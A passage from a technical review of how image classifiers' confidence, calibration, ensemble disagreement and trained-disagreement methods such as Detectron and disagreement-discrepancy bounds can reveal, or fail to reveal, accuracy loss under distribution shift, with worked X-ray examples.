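Visible damage to images can also leave confidence far too high. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and the last was a baseline with no learned features. The team left each encoder unchanged, trained a small linear classifier on its outputs for clean images, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to images at five strengths.

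On four classification datasets, mean accuracy was 84 percent on clean images. It fell to 34 percent under medium cloud and 15 percent under the heaviest cloud, which covered the whole image. It was 8 percent under the heaviest sensor noise, close to guessing. Motion blur reduced accuracy less, to 66 percent at medium strength and 47 percent at full strength.

Almost every model became overconfident. Under medium cloud, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 3.4 to 40 points for the satellite encoders and from 3.8 to 24 points for the photograph encoders. Under the heaviest cloud, it reached 56 points for the satellite encoders and 39 points for the photograph encoders.

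These figures also give a minimum for the fall in average confidence, because average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the ECE. Over all 16 encoders, the ECE averaged about 50 points under the heaviest cloud, so average confidence was at most about 65 percent. On clean images it was at least 80 percent. Average confidence therefore fell by at least 15 points, while accuracy fell by 69. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that a model's own confidence could not reveal the shift, but they tested how well confidence ranks individual cases. A monitor that tracked average confidence would probably have detected the heaviest cloud, although it would have badly underestimated the loss of accuracy.

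Under the heaviest noise, even that monitor would have failed for some encoders. TerraMind, a satellite encoder, had an ECE of 90 points. If that was all overconfidence, its average confidence was at least 90 percent, no lower than on clean images, where it was at most 90 percent. The unlearned baseline had an ECE of 94 points under the same noise, so by the same reasoning its average confidence rose from at most 78 percent on clean images to at least 94 percent as its accuracy collapsed.

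The researchers tried three ways to correct the confidence scores. One was temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images per dataset, which made almost no difference. Under medium cloud, it changed expected calibration error (ECE) from 40.0 to 40.3 points for the satellite encoders and from 24.1 to 25.1 for the photograph encoders.

Under the heaviest cloud, averaging five separately trained classifiers for each encoder cut the ECE of one satellite encoder, OLMo-Base, by 18 points but raised that of another, Prithvi, by 3. Each encoder's five classifiers all used the same encoder output, so the experiment provides little evidence about deep ensembles whose members share nothing.

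Finally, they replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian-process probe, which averages over many plausible classifiers. This roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but raised it from 3.6 to 10.8 points on clean images. A hospital that made the same tradeoff would get less reliable probabilities under normal conditions.

### Abstaining on uncertain cases

Flagging individual cases could still work when the confidence values are wrong, because it only requires that correct predictions tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones. In selective classification, the classifier handles the cases it is confident about and people handle the rest. The share of cases the classifier handles is called its coverage.

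Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far such a system falls short of a perfect ranking, which would place every correct prediction above every mistake. If overall accuracy is A and coverage is c, a perfect ranking gives this accuracy on the accepted cases:

best accuracy = 1 if c ≤ A, and A/c otherwise

For example, if the X-ray classifier is right on 78 percent of all images and handles only the 80 percent it is most confident about, a perfect ranking would make it right on 97.5 percent of the images it handles. If it is right on 85 percent of them, the gap is 12.5 points.

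The paper attributes this gap to five sources: inherently ambiguous cases, a model too simple for the task, confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order, random error from a small test set, and practical problems such as imperfect training and distribution shift. Temperature scaling does little to close the gap because it rarely changes the order. In the paper's experiments, shift added a separate loss, and the paper recommends training methods designed for shifted data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, also shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors while keeping its accuracy high. Buyers therefore have some reason to be careful with confidence scores from a supplier who would lose by admitting failures.

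Lehmann and colleagues tested abstention by rejecting the least confident 10 percent of images. The gain in accuracy shrank to about zero as the corruption got worse, but the formula above shows that much of this decline was unavoidable. Rejecting a tenth of the cases with a perfect ranking would raise accuracy from 84 to 93 percent, but only from 15 to 17 percent, since most of the accepted cases would still be wrong.

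They also reported a measure that allows for this. It is the error rate on accepted cases minus the error rate under a perfect ranking, averaged over every level of coverage. A perfect ranking scores 0, and a random one scores −A ln A, where A is overall accuracy. The mean score was 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 under medium cloud and 0.201 under the heaviest cloud. At the mean accuracies in those conditions, random rankings would score about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28, so the encoders' scores were about a quarter, a half and 70 percent of the random score. These ratios are rough because they come from averages over encoders and datasets, but they suggest that confidence lost most of its value for ranking cases, though it still ranked them somewhat better than chance.

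*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026), a small study, found something similar in a network trained to mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina. It measures accuracy by the Dice score, which ranges from 0 for no overlap between the predicted and true vessels to 1 for complete overlap. Its uncertainty scores reflect how much the prediction for each pixel varies when the network runs several times with small changes. Under strong noise, blur and loss of resolution, Dice fell from 0.764 to 0.186, while the uncertainty scores' AUROC for ranking wrong pixels above right ones fell from 0.765 to 0.655.

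That is still better than chance, but the uncertainty scores helped less in practice. On the original images, handing the most uncertain pixels to a person cut the error rate on the remaining pixels by 45.6 percent. The reduction was 25.0 percent under the strong shift and only 7.9 percent under a mild one. The mild shift had already lowered the AUROC to 0.648, so the scores did not become less useful in step with the fall in accuracy.

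Maganti found a more encouraging pattern on two retinal datasets from other sources. Dice fell by about 6.5 points on both, while the AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 on one and 0.835 on the other. The AUROC may have fallen so little because many of the network's mistakes are at the edges of vessels and the tips of thin ones, where its predictions are unstable anyway. But when the network confidently labels a thin vessel as background, no rule based on uncertainty will send that pixel for review. The results are also tentative, because the main test set has only 20 images and the starting AUROC varies between experiments.

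### How confidence stays high

One cause is the shape of the function the network computes. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function within each. An input that moves steadily away from the training data eventually enters a region with no outer edge. From then on, the logits change linearly, and the difference between the two largest usually keeps growing.

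*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU networks are almost always highly confident far from their training data. With two classes, for example, a difference of 1 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.73. If the input moves five times as far out and the difference grows to 5, confidence rises to 0.993, although the network has learned nothing about such inputs. Images can't move outward forever because pixel values have a fixed range, so their confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1. For images, the researchers proposed a training method that penalises high confidence far from the training data, and it lowered confidence there without reducing accuracy on the original task. A similar growth in the logits could explain why confidence rose under noise for the unlearned satellite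 baseline, but Lehmann and colleagues did not test this.

Confidence can also stay high because the network relies on a spurious feature. In the artificial problem that Garg and colleagues used to analyse ATC, one feature always determines the label and the other usually matches it. Suppose a classifier gives the real feature a weight of 1 and the spurious one a weight of 3, and the real feature's size again varies evenly between 0.2 and 2.2. The spurious feature now always outweighs the real one, so the classifier is wrong whenever the two conflict. If the softmax function takes the weighted sum as the difference between two logits, the classifier's average confidence is 84 percent on those mistakes and 98 percent on correct predictions.

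If the features conflict in 10 percent of source cases and 50 percent of deployment cases, accuracy falls from 90 to 50 percent. Average confidence falls only from 97 to 91 percent, so DoC would estimate accuracy at about 84 percent. ATC would still correctly estimate 50 percent, because in this example every mistake has lower confidence than every correct prediction.

A third possibility is that the encoder's output hardly changes, so the classifier receives almost the same numbers. This seems to have happened with the new subtypes. Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on broad labels learns to ignore the differences between subtypes. That would also explain why the distance score did slightly worse than chance, since the internal features of a new subtype would be no more unusual than those of a familiar one.

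Lehmann and colleagues measured this effect by comparing each encoder's outputs for clean and corrupted versions of the same images. On a scale where 1 means the arrangement of the images is unchanged, the satellite encoders averaged 0.82 and the photograph encoders 0.61. Confident errors on the images whose outputs moved most made up 14 percent of all test images for the satellite encoders and 6 percent for the photograph encoders.

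In all 15 combinations of corruption and strength, encoders whose outputs changed less tended to have larger increases in ECE, although the correlation was statistically significant in only six. This does not establish a cause, because the two groups also differed in size and design. Panopticon, a satellite encoder with a similarity of 0.79, was the least overconfident by the study's count of confident errors.

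### Shifts that lower confidence

Confidence falls under many shifts. Su and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues in which models became less confident as images degraded, and their own corruption experiment gave a similar result. In the satellite study, the photograph encoders had an average ECE of 7 points under medium motion blur, so their confidence had followed accuracy fairly closely. One of them, Swin-Tiny, had an ECE of 9 points under medium cloud, compared with an average of 40 for the satellite encoders.

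Pretraining can also help. When Su and colleagues replaced a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, accuracy on new subtypes fell almost as much as before, by 28.0 points instead of 30.3. But confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2, and the rise in ECE shrank from 19.2 to 12.8. The AUROC of the distance score rose from 0.45 to 0.75. Pretraining on 1,000 detailed classes probably preserves differences between subtypes that a network learns to discard when trained on broad labels.

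The benefit of pretraining seems to depend on what it preserves. In the satellite study, encoders pretrained on satellite images matched those pretrained on photographs in accuracy and calibration on clean images, but had a higher average ECE in all 15 corrupted conditions. A developer therefore can't assume that a model pretrained in its own field will become less confident when conditions change.

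The experiments suggest that confidence is most likely to fall when the shift blurs or hides details that the network uses, and so changes the network's features. Moderate blur and many common corruptions do this. Confidence falls much less when the images are sharp but show unfamiliar subtypes, especially if the training data had little variety within each class. Severe noise may or may not lower confidence, depending on the encoder.

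When prevalence shifts, average confidence changes only because the mix of classes changes. Suppose the X-ray classifier is right on 97 percent of normal images, with an average confidence of 95 percent, and on 70 percent of pneumonia images, with an average confidence of 80 percent. If the share of pneumonia images rises from 10 to 30 percent, accuracy falls by 5.4 points and average confidence by 3 points. If the classifier were more confident on pneumonia images than on normal ones, its average confidence would rise while its accuracy fell.

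Under pure concept shift, average confidence doesn't change, because the classifier computes confidence from the input alone and the mix of inputs is the same as before.

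## Does disagreement between models reveal more?

A network can be confidently wrong because of chance in its training, such as its random starting weights. A second network with different starting weights may predict another class, and comparing their predictions reveals the disagreement without labels. Disagreement alarms depend on networks agreeing on familiar inputs and disagreeing on inputs that the source data did not prepare them for.

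### Several predictions for one input

In a deep ensemble, every network trains on the whole training set, but each starts from different random weights and processes the examples in a different random order, so each ends up with different weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' softmax probabilities:

p̄ₖ(x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₖ(x; θₘ)

Here M is the number of members and θₘ is the weights of member m. Five members need five times as much compute to train and run as one, and five times as much storage. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) summarises the original 2017 tests of the method, in which five members did much better than one and going beyond ten added little.

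Monte Carlo dropout gets its different predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. For Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network perhaps 20 times, and average the results. The predictions vary because each run uses a different selection of units. Developers only need to store one network, but 20 runs take 20 times the computation of one.

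A Bayesian last layer takes less computation. Bayesian methods give a network's weights a probability distribution instead of single values, and average the predictions over that distribution. A Bayesian last layer does this only for the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits, so the rest of the network runs once. If the final layer accounts for 1 percent of the computation, making 20 predictions takes 1.19 times as much computation as making one.

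However, all 20 predictions start from the same features. If an unfamiliar image produces the same features as a familiar one, every version of the last layer receives the same input for both, so the predictions disagree equally on both. This may be one reason averaging five classifiers on a shared encoder gave mixed results in the satellite tests by Lehmann and colleagues.

### Splitting the entropy

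The entropy of the averaged prediction, or total entropy, can be high for two reasons. Every member may be unsure, or each may be sure of a different answer. A simple formula separates them:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members. The second, I, is the mutual information, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The table shows four members' estimates of the probability of pneumonia for three X-rays. Entropy is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

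| Members' probabilities | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.52, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0005 |

The average probability is 0.5 in every row, so a monitor that used only the averaged prediction would treat the three X-rays alike. The image in the first row may be ambiguous, with a faint shadow that radiologists would disagree about. In the second row, the source data probably did not settle some question, and two members learned one answer while two learned the other. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous image.

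The disagreement rate doesn't separate the two because it counts only predicted classes. Four of the six possible pairs of members disagree in both the second and third rows, although the third row has almost no mutual information. Kirsch and Gal (2022) make the general point in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the disagreement rate reflects total uncertainty, much as the entropy of the averaged prediction does.

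This is not necessarily a fault in an alarm for performance loss. Suppose the new X-ray machine produces blurred images and all four members become equally unsure about them. Accuracy falls and total entropy rises, but mutual information stays near zero, so an alarm that used only mutual information would miss the loss.

### A benchmark from 2019

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) carried out what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They used photographs, newsgroup posts, bacterial DNA and records of clicks on advertisements. They distorted the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways at five strengths, producing 80 shifted versions of each test set. In each advertisement record, they replaced some of the categories with random ones. The methods included ensembles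 of ten models and Monte Carlo dropout, which averaged 128 runs on the photographs.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. Each cell shows the median over the shifted versions, followed by the 75th percentile.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
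| Last-layer dropout | 13.6 / 29.2 | 7.1 / 12.3 | 10.0 / 13.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can't be larger than its ECE. So on three-quarters of the distorted ImageNet sets, the ensemble's average confidence was within 5.3 points of its accuracy, while the single network's was within 16.4 points. An operator who used average confidence to estimate accuracy would have benefited a lot from using the ensemble.

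On the advertisements, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, but it still ranked the ads more accurately at most strengths of shift. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that last-layer methods did worse than a plain network on shifted images. The CIFAR-10 figures fit that conclusion, but on ImageNet last-layer dropout had a lower calibration error than the plain network, though it was still well behind the full ensemble.

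The DNA test was harder for every method. The classifiers had learned ten classes of bacteria, and the test data mixed these with 60 others, for which any prediction was wrong. Ensembles did best, but they were right on fewer than 65 percent of the sequences they classified with a confidence of 0.9 or more.

### Object detectors in 2026

Object detectors draw boxes around the objects in an image and label each one. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tested three detectors on ordinary photographs and then on images of bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both correct labels and well-placed boxes. These are some of the results with Monte Carlo dropout:

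| Detector | Measure | Photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Tattoos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | mAP | 0.270 | 0.168 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| | Entropy | 0.796 | 1.101 | 1.310 | 1.569 |
| YOLOv8x | mAP | 0.499 | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.156 |
| | Entropy | 0.00920 | 0.01005 | 0.01030 | 0.01121 |
| RT-DETRx | mAP | 0.449 | 0.393 | 0.201 | 0.137 |
| | Entropy | 0.0936 | 0.0942 | 0.1051 | 0.1247 |

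From photographs to tattoos, all three detectors lost about 70 to 75 percent of their mAP. Entropy rose by 97 percent for Faster R-CNN, but by only 22 percent for YOLOv8x and 33 percent for RT-DETRx. The raw entropies are not comparable because Faster R-CNN divides one unit of probability among all classes, while the other two give each class its own yes-or-no probability. For those two, the researchers averaged the entropies across classes. Even the percentage increases are therefore only roughly comparable.

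Comparisons within a single detector are more informative. YOLOv8x's mAP fell by half between bad weather and sketches, while its entropy rose by 2.5 percent. RT-DETRx's mAP fell by an eighth between photographs and bad weather, while its entropy rose by 0.6 percent. Ordinary variation between batches would probably also trigger an entropy threshold sensitive enough to detect that loss. Faster R-CNN's entropy responded most strongly, but it did not rank the shifts correctly by performance loss. It was higher for handmade objects (1.505) than for sketches (1.310), even though mAP was also higher for handmade objects (0.102 against 0.059).

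Müller and colleagues measured total entropy, so mutual information might have risen more. They also measured entropy only for the objects that a detector found, so an object it missed lowers mAP but adds nothing to the entropy. Their own proposed method, which randomly skips whole blocks of layers instead of single units, responded to the shifts almost the same way as dropout.

### When disagreement equals error

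Suppose two networks are each wrong on 10 percent of inputs. They can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 20 percent, if their mistakes never coincide. At least one network is wrong wherever they disagree. So if we didn't know their error rates and saw them disagree on 12 percent of inputs, we could conclude that, apart from sampling error, their average error rate is at least 6 percent, but we couldn't put an upper limit on it.

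The rate at which two models disagree is often close to their error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with different random starting weights. The networks were wrong on 33.7 percent of test images on average, and pairs disagreed on 30.7 percent. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported a similar match in 2020, but their networks were trained on separate labelled datasets. With the newer approach, developers only need to train a second network on the data they already have.

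Calibration can explain the match. Consider all the networks that one training procedure could produce from different random starts, and take the X-rays for which a share q of them predict pneumonia and the rest predict normal. Two networks drawn at random disagree on such an X-ray with this probability:

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

If q is 0.9, they disagree 18 percent of the time. Suppose the networks as a group are calibrated, so that 90 percent of the X-rays with q = 0.9 really do show pneumonia. A random network is wrong with probability 0.1 on the X-rays that show pneumonia and 0.9 on the others, so its error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 18 percent. The disagreement rate and the error rate are equal for every value of q, and so for the batch as a whole. They match because, when the group is calibrated, an X-ray's true label is distributed like the prediction of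 one more random network.

Without calibration, the disagreement rate can differ greatly from the error rate. If only 60 percent of those X-rays show pneumonia once the new machine is in use, the networks still disagree on 18 percent of them, but their error rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 42 percent.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between average disagreement and average error cannot exceed a calibration error that takes every class into account. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this limit was about 10 points and the actual gap was 3. They also tested whether disagreement matched error under shift, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For pretrained networks, the two approximately matched in nine of the 12 possible changes of style. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

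Kirsch and Gal object that the argument is circular. The proof requires calibration on the deployment data, but a developer needs deployment labels to check this and could use those labels to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of the critique.

The critics also tested whether calibration carries over to different data by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and applying them to CINIC-10, which has the same classes but includes downsized ImageNet photographs. Calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on CIFAR-10, and was worse overall on CINIC-10. The limit on the gap is therefore looser when models disagree more or the data have shifted, which is when a developer most needs it to be tight.

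The same experiment gives some support for using disagreement as a signal. Error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, and the gap between them levelled off. A monitor could use such a relationship to detect a rise in error, but the calibration proof does not explain it, so there is little reason to assume it will hold under a new shift. Kirsch and Gal also note that average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimated accuracy better than disagreement did in the 2022 tests by Garg and colleagues.

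### Agreement-on-the-line

Another approach compares many networks and does not require calibration. It builds on an observation by Miller and colleagues that networks' accuracies on shifted data, plotted against their accuracies on source data, often fall on a straight line. This line could be used to predict a network's accuracy after the shift, but fitting it requires labelled shifted data.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that agreement between models often follows nearly the same line as accuracy. Agreement is one minus the disagreement rate, so a developer can plot it without labels.

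The points follow a straight line more closely after a probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50 percent into 0, 90 percent into 1.28 and 99 percent into 2.33, and so spreads out the values near 100 percent. In its simple form, the estimate has five steps:

1. Collect several networks for the same task and measure each one's accuracy on labelled source data.
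2. For each pair of networks, measure agreement on the source data and on the deployment data.
3. Transform the agreement rates and fit a line, Φ⁻¹(deployment agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
4. Check how closely the points follow the line.
5. If they follow it closely, estimate the accuracy of the deployed network as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(A_S) + b), where A_S is its source accuracy.

On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, the fitted values were a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a network with 90 percent source accuracy, these values give an estimated accuracy of 81.4 percent. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6 percent.

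Seven of their eight main tests used at least 150 networks each, and the other used 50. On six of the shifts, both lines fitted with an R² of 0.97 or more. The researchers report an average error of at most two points on datasets where the relationship holds.

The other two shifts were Camelyon17, a medical dataset in which the hospital changes, and a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in new places. The fit was weakest on Camelyon17, which is discouraging for hospitals. R² there was only 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy, compared with 0.42 and 0.74 on the wildlife photographs. A developer who finds agreement points this scattered can infer, before any labels arrive, that the line is not a safe basis for an estimate. Baek and colleagues say that their method still beat its competitors on such shifts, but with larger errors.

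A close linear fit for agreement does not guarantee an accurate estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, another newly collected test set, R² for agreement was 0.996, but the agreement line was steeper than the accuracy line. For a network with 90 percent source accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimate of 80.2 percent, which is 4.5 points above the 75.7 percent given by the accuracy line. A developer without labels can check how closely agreement follows a straight line, but has to assume that this line matches the accuracy line.

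The match also seems to hold only for neural networks. With linear models, random forests and several other older methods, agreement often followed a different line from accuracy, so a hospital whose risk model is a random forest could not rely on this estimate. The estimate requires many networks, but they can come from a single training run, because versions saved at different points in one run also fell on the line.

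### Shared errors and larger networks

None of these methods can detect a mistake that every network makes, and networks trained on the same data may share many mistakes. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence of this overlap. For pairs with the same training data, the disagreement rate was 3 percentage points below the error rate. For pairs with separate data and separate starting weights, it was 1.2 points above (34.8 against 33.6 percent). Separate data seems to reduce the overlap, but if a developer has to split one labelled dataset to get it, each network learns from fewer examples.

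Even when the disagreement rate between two models exactly equals their error rate, the models share many mistakes. Suppose two networks for a two-class task are each wrong on 20 percent of X-rays and disagree on 20 percent. The deployed network is wrong on half of the disputed X-rays, and the second network is wrong on the other half. The deployed network is therefore wrong alone on 10 percent of all X-rays, and both networks are wrong on another 10 percent. The disagreement rate estimates the error rate perfectly here, but if the hospital sent only disputed X-rays to a radiologist, it would catch only half of the deployed network's mistakes.

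Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement adds anything to the uncertainty that individual members already express. They trained five networks for each of ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on newly collected photographs, photographs from other sources and corrupted images. Instead of entropy, they measured uncertainty as U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which splits in a similar way:

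U(p̄) = variance between members + average U of the members

The variance was higher on shifted images. But when the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally unsure on average, the variance was nearly the same, with differences that were either a few percent at most or not statistically significant. Members disagreed more under shift because each member was unsure about more of the images. Disagreement would therefore add little to a monitor that already tracks the members' average uncertainty.

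This matters most for sharp images of new subtypes, on which single networks stayed far too confident in the tests by Su and colleagues. Abe and colleagues did not test that kind of shift, but if the pattern extends to such images, ensemble members will mostly agree on them too.

The researchers tested whether one larger network could replace an ensemble. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks predicted about as well as a single, much wider network of similar design. The ensemble and the wide network also tended to improve most over one ResNet-18 on the same images. Under shift, ensembles were as accurate and as well calibrated as one would expect of single networks with the same source performance. The researchers accept that an ensemble outperforms its own members, but they claim that a suitable larger network can provide the same benefits.

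An earlier result from Ovadia and colleagues seems to conflict with this. Doubling the number of filters in their networks did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and strong distortion, while ensembles did better on both. The findings are compatible if the wider networks also performed worse than the ensembles on source data, since Abe and colleagues compare models with equal source performance. A developer still can't assume that every larger network can replace an ensemble.

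Many operators do not have this choice because they buy a finished model and cannot enlarge it. Measuring disagreement requires only the model's predictions, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so a hospital could train a second network and compare the two. Disagreement might not be nearly equal to error for such a pair, because their experiments paired networks with the same design and training procedure. The hospital's network could also make the same mistakes as the supplier's, so some researchers train the second model to disagree with the first.

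## Can models be trained to disagree where the deployed one fails?

Suppose staff took every pneumonia image in the X-ray source data on a portable machine and every normal image on a fixed one. One classifier could learn to detect a shadow on the lung and another to detect signs of the portable machine, and both would be right on every held-out source image. If the hospital then starts to use the portable machine at random, the two classifiers will disagree on half of the new images, and there is no way to tell from the source data which one is right.

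The members of an ordinary ensemble may all learn the same rule, so they may never reveal the problem. Several methods therefore search for a different rule by training a second model to do well on source data while disagreeing with the deployed model on the new inputs. If this succeeds, the deployed model's answers on those inputs depend on something the source data could not confirm, though they may still be correct. In the example, the disagreement rate is 50 percent whichever classifier the hospital has deployed, but accuracy stays at 100 percent if that classifier relies on the lungs and falls to 50 percent if it relies on the machine.

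### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turned this search into an alarm called Detectron. Detectron adapts Rejectron, a 2020 algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues that trained models to disagree so that a classifier could refuse doubtful inputs. Rejectron handled only two classes and had no safeguard against overfitting.

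Detectron starts from a copy of the deployed model and continues its training on two sets at once. On labelled source data, the copy minimises the usual classification loss. On the new inputs, it minimises a disagreement loss:

disagreement loss = −(1/(N − 1)) Σ ln pₖ(x), summed over every class k except the deployed model's prediction

N is the number of classes. The loss is lowest when the copy assigns zero probability to the deployed model's class and equal probability to each of the others. With two classes, this amounts to training on flipped labels.

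The disagreement loss has a small weight of 1/(n + 1) for each of the n new inputs. Suppose a correct source prediction is worth one point and there are 50 new images, so contradicting the deployed model on each is worth 1/51 of a point. Contradicting it on all 50 is then worth 50/51 of a point, less than one more correct source prediction. Training therefore favors disagreement only where it barely reduces the copy's accuracy on source data.

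The full test for batches of n inputs has four steps:

1. Draw n unseen source inputs and train up to five copies, one after another, to disagree on them. Each copy works only on the inputs where all earlier copies still agreed with the deployed model.
2. Record the share of the n inputs on which at least one copy disagreed.
3. Repeat this 100 times with different source inputs, and use the 95th percentile of the shares as the threshold.
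4. In use, train up to five copies on n deployment inputs in the same way, and sound an alarm if the share is above the threshold.

The comparison with source data matters because a large network can learn to disagree with the deployed model on almost any input. In tests on small photographs, long training pushed the disagreement rate towards 100 percent on both familiar and shifted images, so the test could no longer tell them apart. The researchers therefore train briefly and stop early if accuracy on source validation data falls by more than five points. With batches of 100 photographs, ten training steps were enough to separate familiar from shifted batches almost perfectly.

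Training for disagreement improved detection much more on Camelyon17 than on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. With 50 images from a new hospital in Camelyon17, Detectron detected the shift in 96 percent of trials, while disagreement within an ordinary ensemble detected it in 13 percent. On CIFAR-10.1, the rates were 83 and 74 percent. A second version of Detectron replaces the disagreement rate with the entropy of the average prediction of the deployed model and its copies. This version was usually at least as sensitive, and Ginsberg and colleagues recommend it for detection.

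Unlike agreement-on-the-line, Detectron also works with decision trees. The training program adds several copies of each new input, each labeled with a different class from the one the deployed model predicted.

The 5 percent false-alarm rate applies only when the new inputs come from the same distribution as the source data. All the shifts in the main tests lowered performance, so those tests do not show how often a harmless shift would trigger Detectron. The researchers' proof also links extra disagreement only to a change in the inputs, not to a loss of accuracy. They report that a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities quickly set off the alarm on photographs of other people, and they worry that such alarms could prevent useful models from being used on new populations.

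### An upper limit on the error rate

An alarm gives a hospital no figure for how bad the loss might be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar search to put an upper limit on the error rate. They call the second model a critic, and they define the disagreement discrepancy between the deployed model h and a critic h′ as:

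Δ(h, h′) = disagreement rate on deployment data − disagreement rate on source data

If the critic always gave the correct label, its disagreement with h would be h's error rate, and h's deployment error would equal its source error plus Δ. No such critic is available, so the researchers train one to make Δ as large as they can. They then assume that the correct labels would not give a larger Δ. Under this assumption, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

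deployment error ≤ source error + Δ(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of held-out source and deployment inputs, and the square root allows for sampling error. Suppose the X-ray classifier is wrong on 10 percent of 1,000 validation images, and a critic disagrees with it on 4 percent of those images and on 20 percent of 2,000 new ones. Δ is then 16 points. With δ = 0.01, the sampling term adds 10 points, so the deployment error rate is at most 36 percent. With 10,000 images of each kind, the sampling term would be only 3.4 points.

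The critic is only a linear classifier that takes either the deployed network's internal features or its logits as input. Rosenfeld and Garg train it with the usual loss to match the deployed model on source data. To make it disagree on deployment data, they devised a new loss, ln(1 + exp(a − b))/ln 2, where a is the critic's logit for the deployed model's class and b is the average of its other logits. Some earlier losses could become very small while the critic still agreed with the deployed model on most inputs. A weak critic makes the limit too low, so they train several and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

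They tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including Camelyon17, satellite photographs and the BREEDS tasks with unseen subtypes. The table compares it with confidence-based estimates, after temperature scaling. The middle column gives the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the estimate.

| Method | True error within estimate | Mean absolute error, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
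| Average confidence | 12% | 10.6 |
| Difference of confidences | 17% | 10.5 |
| ATC with entropy | 30% | 6.7 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 26% | 6.9 |
| Bound from internal features | 100% | 28.1 |
| Bound from logits | 99% | 15.0 |
| Bound from logits, no sampling term | 76% | 8.3 |

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) gave the estimates closest to the true error, but they were too optimistic in 70 percent of cases. The researchers also added a safety margin, fitted on the other datasets, to the confidence-based estimates. The adjusted estimates still fell short of the intended reliability, and their average error was larger than the bound's.

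The bound is safe mainly because it is pessimistic. For the X-ray classifier, it would be about 20 percent even if nothing had changed, since the source error and the sampling term are 10 points each. A hospital could use it to check that accuracy has not collapsed, but not to confirm a five-point loss.

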